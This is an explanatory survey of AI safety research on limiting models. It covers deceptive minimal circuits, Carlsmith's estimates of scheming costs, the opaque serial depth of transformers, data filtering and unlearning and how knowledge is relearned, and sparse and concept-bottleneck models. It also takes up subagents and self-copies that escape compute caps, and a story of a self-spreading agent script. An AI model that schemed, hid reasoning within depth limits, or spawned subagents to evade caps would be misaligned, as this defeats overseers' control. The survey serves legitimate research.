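Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that performs a task can't contain a hidden goal. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well, and the answer during training is always yes, replacing that part with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that never switches to predicting badly.

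This intuition is hard to prove, partly because nobody has precisely defined such an optimiser. The natural proof would give a method for turning any circuit that contains one into a smaller circuit that does not. But the optimiser's reasoning may be intertwined with the rest of the circuit, or even scrambled by cryptography, in which case no efficient method would work.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, constructed a case in which the smallest circuit behaves deceptively. The idea is that the smallest circuit for a varied task may have to learn. Suppose a circuit must classify images after seeing some labelled examples. Suppose also that a ready-made classifier for one type of image takes 10,000 gates, and a circuit that trains a classifier from the examples takes 50 million. With 100 types of image, storing every classifier takes a million gates. With 10,000 types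 it takes 100 million, so the learning circuit is smaller. The learning circuit searches for a classifier that works, and the one it finds need not be small.

The construction makes two assumptions:

1. There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a required average performance works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.

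Hubinger then merges the tasks into one, in which each run is one of the original tasks, chosen at random. A circuit reaches the required performance on the merged task exactly when it reaches the required average on the original set, so the smallest circuit that does so is the same for both. By the second assumption, this circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs.

A commenter pointed out that the merging step uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other behaviour. The step shows only that a question about a set of tasks is equivalent to a question about a single task. The argument therefore depends on its two assumptions, and neither has a proof.

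Another commenter doubted the first assumption. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution, but the smallest circuit need not be one that anybody could write. The commenter argued that a requirement that removes needless deception should remove needless search too. Hubinger replied that storing the answers takes too much space when there are enough tasks. For example, it is hard to see what would work better than a step-by-step search for the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would do worse in such cases, but still expected clever shortcuts to do better than learning.

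If Hubinger is right, the smallest circuit still searches for a policy that solves the problem. The penalty on computation applies to the circuit as a whole, but the circuit does not apply it to the policies it searches through. Hubinger left open whether some other penalty would carry over to those policies, and concluded that penalising computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

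### Penalties on time and penalties on length

A penalty on description length may make hidden goals more likely. A program that tries plans until one scores well can be short even if it takes a long time to run. Hubinger argues that the shortest program for a sufficiently complex task is probably a powerful optimiser with a very simple goal. Many such goals would give it a reason to perform well in training, but few would match what its designers want. Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, since it penalises only program length. He blamed "too much compute".

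A penalty on running time, like the one in the speed prior, discourages both long searches and extra checks. But as Christiano noted, almost all practical training also favours simplicity, for example because neural networks reuse the same weights in many places. The effect in practice therefore depends on which pressure is stronger.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tried to compare them. "Scheming" here means performing well in training to gain power later. A wide range of goals could motivate scheming, so training can select a very simple one. To estimate how many parameters this saves, Carlsmith supposed that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model, and a schemer with a trivially simple goal would save at most that much. The real saving is probably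 far smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to imitate it. A goal only has to point to a concept the model already has, and picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits.

To estimate how much extra time scheming takes, Carlsmith imagined a network that performs up to 10,000 serial steps on each input. If it takes ten steps to conclude that performing well in training is worthwhile, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available steps. As a percentage, this is a thousand times the largest saving in parameters. Checking for a safe moment to escape would take more steps, and so would sabotaging work during training while keeping a cover story consistent. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra time outweighs the advantage in simplicity.

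The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the model repeats this reasoning on every input. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model with some form of memory might not have to. If it reached the conclusion once and relied on it while writing 10,000 tokens, the ten steps would be only 0.00001% of the total, which is less than the largest saving in parameters. The comparison also assumes that a given percentage of computation matters as much to the training process as the same percentage of parameters, and there is no particular reason why it should.

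Carlsmith thinks other influences, such as how early training stops, could easily outweigh both effects. He estimated the overall chance of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AI systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

Developers could make computing time matter more by giving models less computation. Carlsmith notes that some ways of doing this amount to using less capable models. *Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?"*, a summary of Hubinger's 2022 talk, concludes that models biased towards using less computation would not be competitive.

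### How far a transformer can compute before it writes

Language models already have one tight limit on computation. Most are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for all the earlier tokens, but results only move upwards. After the last layer, the model chooses a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. In an ordinary transformer, writing a token is the only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one.

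The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another before the model writes something, but not how much work the model can do in parallel. For example, a system that reads a row of 1,000 digits one at a time needs about 1,000 steps to find out whether the number of ones is odd or even. If it combines neighbouring digits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only ten rounds. The number of rounds is the *depth* of the computation.

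*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises several theorems showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what shallow Boolean circuits can. The depth of these circuits either stays constant as the input gets longer or grows with the logarithm of its length, depending on the theorem's assumptions.

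According to widely believed conjectures, circuits this shallow can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. One problem thought to be beyond them is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing actions with uncertain results so as to maximise the total reward. If the conjectures are true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all such planning problems without writing out intermediate steps.

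A chain of thought removes this barrier because every token adds another pass through the layers, so the number of serial steps the model can take grows in proportion to the number of tokens it writes. Suppose a prompt describes a circuit of 5,000 gates, each of which depends on the one before. A 60-layer transformer can't evaluate the gates one after another in a single pass. But it can in principle write down the value of one gate per token, working out each from values it has already written, and so evaluate the whole circuit in 5,000 tokens.

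The theorems are about what happens as inputs grow without limit. They do not show that a particular model cannot solve a problem of a particular size, and they easily allow ten steps of reasoning about whether to appear compliant.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this limit. They treat a system's whole computation as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as each token. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of two.

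Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the depths given here are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger model's.

Other designs can be far deeper. If a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, its depth is multiplied by the number of times it does so. A thousand such steps would increase the depth of the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. If a model can store unreadable internal states and return to them in later sessions, its depth has no fixed limit.

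The figure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces many tokens at once and revises them over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at no more than 23,571 if people can read the intermediate versions and 608,016 if they can't. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model is 21,235.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a rule for deciding this before training begins. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and its developers have neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to treat the output as another type of data. The rule still counts a chain of thought as readable if further training happens to make it garbled. For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of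 d (the number of values it holds for each token) and a text of S tokens, the resulting depth is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width adds only 240. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years.

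These figures count elementary operations, and each layer in the example has a depth of 82 operations, so a total depth of 4,920 does not mean 4,920 steps of reasoning. If one step of reasoning took a whole layer, Carlsmith's ten steps would take up a sixth of the network's depth instead of 0.1%, although some of the network's other work could happen at the same time.

### What models can solve without writing

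Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, and a model may use little of it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measures what one of OpenAI's models can do in practice. The test used 37 sets of problems, 31 of which need only a short answer. Astra was told to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and used no reasoning tokens. The aim was to find its 50% *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

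Many of the problems were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the test. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Adding only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave 43 minutes. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave an estimate of 9 minutes.

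The researchers think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. That estimate depends heavily on tasks that nobody ran, so the scores on real problems are more informative. Without writing any reasoning, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 78% of chess puzzles, but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, a related number puzzle.

In September 2026, Subramani informally tested how many facts Astra could chain together internally. The 24 prompts included newly invented questions, which makes it unlikely that the model had seen the answers in training. Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered 540 times without reasoning tokens. One question required them to identify a city, the airport that serves it, the inventor the airport is named after, and the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's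 surname. The table shows how often the models were right as the description of the city became less direct.

| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

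Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five links, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. Astra also failed some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes is therefore an average over very different abilities, and following long chains of dependent steps is among the weaker ones.

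Greater depth may explain only part of Astra's lead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the company's previous models. Some reports suggest Astra runs the same layers more than once, and Subramani suspects this gives it several chances to look up facts stored in the early layers. If so, two models of equal depth could differ greatly in how much they can work out silently.

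Meaningless text can help too. In the study that estimated Astra's horizon, appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem raised its score by about 12 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, extra tokens like these allow more parallel computation but add hardly any depth, so a cap on depth alone would not stop a model from using them.

The reasoning behind a hidden goal may be short enough to fit within these limits. According to Carlsmith, people who expect scheming to be easy think a model only has to notice that its goals will fare better if training doesn't change them, and that performing well is the way to avoid being changed. Each may be harder than recalling the name of an airport, but a model that can follow four or five links has enough steps for both. A cap tight enough to exclude such short reasoning would also exclude much of the reasoning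 that makes the model useful. A looser cap could still hinder longer tasks, such as judging whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap, if the model had to complete them without writing anything down.

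## What do limits on trained models achieve, and what do they cost?

A cap on serial depth restricts how far a model can reason without writing out intermediate steps, but not what it knows. Developers can limit what a trained model represents by removing a subject from its training data, by removing knowledge after training, or by restricting the structure of the network. Filtering the data can leave a small model with little factual knowledge of a subject, with almost no measured loss in its other abilities. Filtering is much less effective at limiting skills that build on general ability. Removal after training mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Restricting the structure can make a network easier to understand, but sparse networks need at least a hundred times more computation to reach the same ability.

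### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document containing at least two keywords. This removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. Since "pathogen" was a keyword, many of these documents were probably harmless. The looser filter passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

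The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone and made a second version in which the model never sees the options together. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they also did worse than the unfiltered model, but a method applied after training lowered scores further.

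The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But these models were weak even for their size, and a loss in performance might appear only in stronger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large, well-trained models benefit even from text that ordinary quality filters would remove. Discarding 8% of documents may therefore do more harm to a frontier model.

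Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 305 million tokens about the withheld subject, over 10,000 steps, and found that the filtered ones remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the text in the original training, and they accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good enough data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the result, arguing that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning and that filtering may have added little resistance.

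Models trained on filtered data lacked the facts that had been removed, but they could still use those facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 "open-book" questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they still had enough general biology and reasoning ability to understand the passages.

Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies, such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents.

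### Filtering words instead of documents

If a long article about farming contains one paragraph on vaccines, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the most effective version of the method replaced each one with a placeholder before training.

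A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. A model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, but not in other subjects.

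Removing medical knowledge from a model can make it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained models to do this, the one with medical tokens filtered out of its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. It only had to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make one answer questions about neurology and refuse questions about infectious disease.

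The method depends on a good classifier. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more of the knowledge that developers want to keep.

Even small amounts of data that a filter misses matter, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain in its training data, or from examples in its prompt.

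### Withholding a skill from a capable model

The Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

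| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The rest of the improvement probably came from general ability. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up its later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and reinforcement learning tasks. With this material removed, the model could still read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and test its ideas, which is much of what hacking involves. This result supports the objection that general ability may not divide into removable parts.

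The Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking and isn't a test of filtering from the start of training. A model filtered from the start might have lost more of that ability. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing an open model that advanced the frontier of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless.

K3.1 Pro remained strong at general programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. To measure how much the removal reduced the model's capabilities, one would have to compare the released version with the version trained without the removal.

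Whether a capable model can infer information its developers withheld depends on the kind of information. It can't deduce the result of a drug trial from general principles, because the result depends on what happened to the patients, but it may be able to work out how to exploit a software flaw, because it can read the code and test each guess.

### Hiding knowledge and erasing it

*Unlearning* is the removal of knowledge from a model after training. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays the same. The model then answers questions on the unwanted subject badly, but the knowledge may only be hidden. If so, it is still in the parameters and a small change can make it usable again, whereas a model would have to relearn erased knowledge from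 scratch.

One way to test whether a model has lost facts or still holds them is to take 100 unrelated facts it has supposedly forgotten, retrain it on 80 of them, and ask about the other 20. The model can't infer those 20 from the 80, so if it answers correctly, it must have kept them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites 2024 work by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88% of supposedly forgotten knowledge.

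Retraining on unrelated text can have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues treated their unfiltered model with *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. When they trained it on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the safeguard quickly stopped working. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. Since the articles were not about the withheld subject, most of the knowledge that came back must have been in the model all along.

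Something similar happens when developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that such training often adds a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise reports that existing unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge and are not meaningfully more robust than safety training.

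Newer methods hold up better against questions. The method in *BLADE* (2026) holds up well against rephrased questions and prompts designed to get round safeguards, but its performance degrades when someone retrains the model on the forgotten material. That may be acceptable if people can use the model only through its developer's website, but it is a serious weakness if they can download it.

Unlearning therefore restricts access to facts more than it removes them, and a model does not have to infer facts it still contains. Unlearning can restrict a model more than filtering does in one respect. In the open-book test, circuit breaking stopped models from using biological information even when the passage they were given contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better than either alone, but no combination withstood both retraining and a passage containing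 the answer.

### Suppressing or isolating knowledge during training

Developers can also try to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered medical documents out of the training data, which removed a fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

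They compared this with other methods by retraining each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The last two columns give the change in prediction error relative to the unfiltered model, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to recover | Error on general text | Error on biology answers |
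|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression made recovery about 20 times slower than document filtering alone did, and this advantage was larger in bigger models. It hardly affected the prediction of general text, but it raised the error on general-knowledge questions by 0.16, the same as RMU, compared with 0.03 for document filtering. All four methods worsened performance in biology, which overlaps with medicine.

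Even the most resistant model recovered after training on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. O'Brien and colleagues reported far greater resistance, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style before it has learned enough facts to pass an exam.

Teaching a model falsehoods has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately incorrect biology to the training data, expecting them to strengthen the effect of filtering, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

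Another approach is to keep the unwanted knowledge in a part of the network that developers can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method in which documents labelled as dangerous change only certain parameters. Once those parameters begin to specialise, dangerous documents that were not labelled also change mainly those parameters. This makes the method more tolerant of labelling mistakes than filtering, where every missed document changes parameters throughout the network.

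Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into new "experts" in a model made up of these subnetworks, which handle different inputs. Some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts, and removing the new ones also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

### Networks with few connections

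A network's structure can limit how it computes without excluding any subject from what it learns. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron combines many signals. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. At that rate, a layer connecting 2,000 signals to 8,000 neurons would keep 16,000 of its 16 million weights, an average of two inputs per neuron.

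The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The part that remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. One determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and a second encodes whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

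Another circuit detects whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused the mistake in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, and that sparse models can reveal something about ordinary ones. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that many of the remaining weights make sense even when examined one at a time.

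Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights, including zeros, the same makes it less capable. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as a dense model of the same ability.

With the number of non-zero weights held fixed, larger networks were both more capable and easier to understand. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They suggest using sparse models to help explain dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model to match the computations of an already trained dense model, and also trained a translation between the two models' internal signals.

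Sparsity limits how a network combines information, which limits the form its reasoning can take. The facts and concepts it learns still depend on its training data, so a sparse model trained on dangerous material could learn some of it. Sparsity might improve safety by letting people find that knowledge when they inspect the network.

### Predictions through named concepts

A *concept-bottleneck model* comes closer to confining a system to human concepts. It first estimates values for a fixed list of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. To identify a bird's species, for example, it might first estimate whether the wings are red and whether the beak is curved. A person can check the estimates and correct one to see how the prediction changes.

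The bottleneck can leak information that the listed concepts don't cover. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, but if the model gives each concept a probability to two decimal places, there are about 10²⁰ possible combinations. The model can then learn to use the difference between 0.62 and 0.63 for "red wings" to carry information about something else, such as the bird's tail. It would be using an unlisted concept, much like the substitute concepts Benson-Tilsen described. Rounding every estimate to yes or no would remove most of this extra capacity, but might make the predictions less accurate if the list lacks something the task requires.

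In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) test image models for such leaks and for other properties, such as whether a concept responds to the right part of the picture and whether it is free of unrelated information. They find trade-offs, so a model that does well on one property may do worse on another. Sensible concept names are therefore not enough to show that a model uses the concepts as a person would.

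Even without leaks, the list limits only the final step, and the network that estimates the concepts may represent anything. The list also has to be good enough for the task, which is feasible for identifying birds but much harder for open-ended work. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) makes this criticism and replaces the list with a written summary. For instance, a model might have to describe what a student understands and then predict the student's future answers from that description. A summary can express far more than a fixed list, so it limits the model's concepts much less.

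A language model can work with concepts without becoming less capable. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict abstract units as well as words. It averaged 39.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a baseline without those units. But the model learned the units itself and they have no names, so this result does not show how much performance a language model would lose if it were restricted to concepts that people understand.

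## Does a limit on one component limit the whole system?

A limit on one component limits the whole system only if the other components can't supply what the limited one lacks. Filtering and sparsity apply to a trained model, but people increasingly use models together with files, tools and other agents. Whether a limit holds therefore depends on the system boundary, meaning which parts count as the system.

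For example, a program called a controller may write prompts for a model, test its answers and prompt it again until one passes. Sunehag notes that if the system's boundary contains only the model, each prompt is an input from outside. If it also contains the controller, the prompts are part of the system's own work. When an answer takes 50 attempts, each attempt is a separate run of the system under the narrow boundary, while all 50 are part of a single run under the wide one.

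### One model in four settings

Suppose a developer puts three limits on a model. The computation limit is that it can write at most 10,000 tokens per run. The concept limit is that its training data left out a dangerous subject. The optimisation limit is that it picks each answer at random from the top 1% of a trusted base distribution. If the model works alone and answers a single question, all three limits hold.

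A model with a notebook, a file that it can read and write between runs, can finish a calculation that doesn't fit into one run. If the calculation needs 200,000 tokens, the model can save its place and finish over a few dozen runs. The optimisation limit still applies to each answer, but it is far weaker for a sequence of answers because the notebook lets the model carry out a plan in stages. The concept limit still holds if the notebook starts empty, but it is weaker if someone pastes in a textbook chapter, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use withheld facts when a passage supplied them.

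A code interpreter weakens all three limits. With 50 tokens, the model can write a program that tests a billion candidates, and the program's work does not count towards the token cap. The optimisation limit applies to the model's choice of program but not to what the program does. Programmers routinely write code that ranks a million options and takes the best, so such a program is quite ordinary under the base distribution. A program can also find patterns for which the model has no concept, or use library methods the model never learned.

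In the last setting, the model can start copies of itself. If every copy starts one more in each round, there are about a million copies after 20 rounds, and together they can write ten billion tokens. Selecting among their answers also undoes much of the optimisation limit. If 1,000 copies each pick from the top 1% and a program keeps the highest-scoring result, an answer can become up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base, instead of 100 times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a small agent that gains computing power by using copies of itself could easily attempt a brute-force search and so run into the Goodhart effect. The concept limit holds up best, because the copies have the same weights and lack the same knowledge.

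Groups of agents may also acquire goals that none of their members started with. Sunehag argues that organising a collective can produce shared commitments beyond the tasks users assigned, including a commitment to keep the collective going. Giving each agent a bounded goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the group's goal will be bounded. Sunehag recommends training agents to let users decide how the agents organise themselves.

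### A dangerous plan from a model with no goals

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay written partly as a story, describes a text predictor that seems too limited to be dangerous. It has no goals or memory, and one pass through its network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about where it is or what computer it is running on.

A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model answers with a short script:

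1. Ask the model for a list of ways to get the most paperclips by tomorrow.
2. For each suggestion, ask the model for code that carries it out.
3. Run the code.

To write this script, the model only has to recognise that language models can write simple programs and that calling one repeatedly is an effective way to try many ideas. The model doesn't need to have the goal of making paperclips itself. The script contains that goal and repeats it at the start of every prompt.

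The user in the story reads the script and doesn't run it, but the essay then describes what could have happened if they had. The script might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, the model points out in one call that the calls are badly coordinated and suggests keeping track of the time. In another call, it rewrites the main program so that later calls receive this information. The programs spread to other machines using a command saved in the user's history, and one branch starts to record its results in a database. This branch becomes much better coordinated than the others and shuts them down. The model is no more intelligent than before, and each call still amounts to ten seconds of thought, but the system around it now has a memory and a lasting goal.

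According to the essay, forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could recommend using a different model. The danger comes from the model being very good at finding effective answers, since building an agent is often one.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Many ten-second steps have to add up to long, competent work, but errors might accumulate until the programs fail. The model also has to give unusually effective answers, although its training mostly rewarded it for predicting ordinary text. A model that stayed close to what people usually write might name another shop. Finally, someone has to run the script with access to money, a network and other computers. That assumption has become easier to accept because people now routinely let AI agents write and run code.

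A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that the essay presents a high-level intuition as though it were an argument. The commenter also rejected the idea that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power as clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. Part of this dispute is about where to draw the system boundary, since the essay counts the first script as an agent but not the model that wrote it.

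Another commenter pointed out that most highly optimised results, such as a measurement of a piece of wood to the nearest atom, are harmless. The reply was that a measurement is safe because it leaves so little freedom in the answer, whereas a plan for getting paperclips can involve almost anything.

The essay goes too far when it concludes that all models will eventually kill people through agents. Its story supports the narrower claim that limits on a model's goals, memory and thinking time do not carry over to a program the model writes. A simple limit on the whole system does work in the story, because nothing happens unless the user runs the script.

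### Why a limited agent may remove its limits

The text predictor has no reason to escape its limits, but an agent with a goal often does, because more computing power is an instrumental goal. In the earlier example of the exact and quick programs, the best score was 6 on the original machine and 8 on one four times faster. An agent on the original machine would therefore gain from the upgrade if it gave up less than 2 points to get it, whatever the points stand for.

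An agent may be able to get around a limit without breaking any rule, by creating a subagent, a second agent with the same goal. Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, describes creating a powerful subagent as a solution for many of the goals an AI could have. His earlier post *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) applies this to a cap on computer cycles. Suppose an agent is allowed to use a trillion steps, and it takes a billion to write a program and start it on a rented computer. The program has no cap, so the task receives far more computation than the designers intended, even though the agent stays within its own limit.

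Banning subagents is difficult because nobody has a good definition of a subagent. A corporation, a persuaded employee and a thousand pieces of code on different computers might all count, and an agent could get around the ban by creating a kind of subagent that the definition missed.

Armstrong explored a test based on how much information a subagent processes. In the example, a robot must fetch a paperclip from behind one of 100 doors, and an announcement will reveal the right door after the robot's maker goes to sleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds, so the second robot is making a decision its maker could not have made in advance. Armstrong still expected the test to fail without some further idea. A commenter suspected that removing a superintelligence's incentive to create subagents would be much easier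 than preventing it from creating them, and Armstrong agreed.

A game show example in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) illustrates how a limit on optimisation can create this incentive by itself. Sally is a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the ten and could expect 9. Sally can therefore reach her target by turning herself into a maximiser before the toss. She would not need to change if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but she would then be acting like a maximiser.

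A bounded goal removes the incentive to change in this case. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to Sally, her expected utility is 8.5 whether she takes nine or waits for ten.

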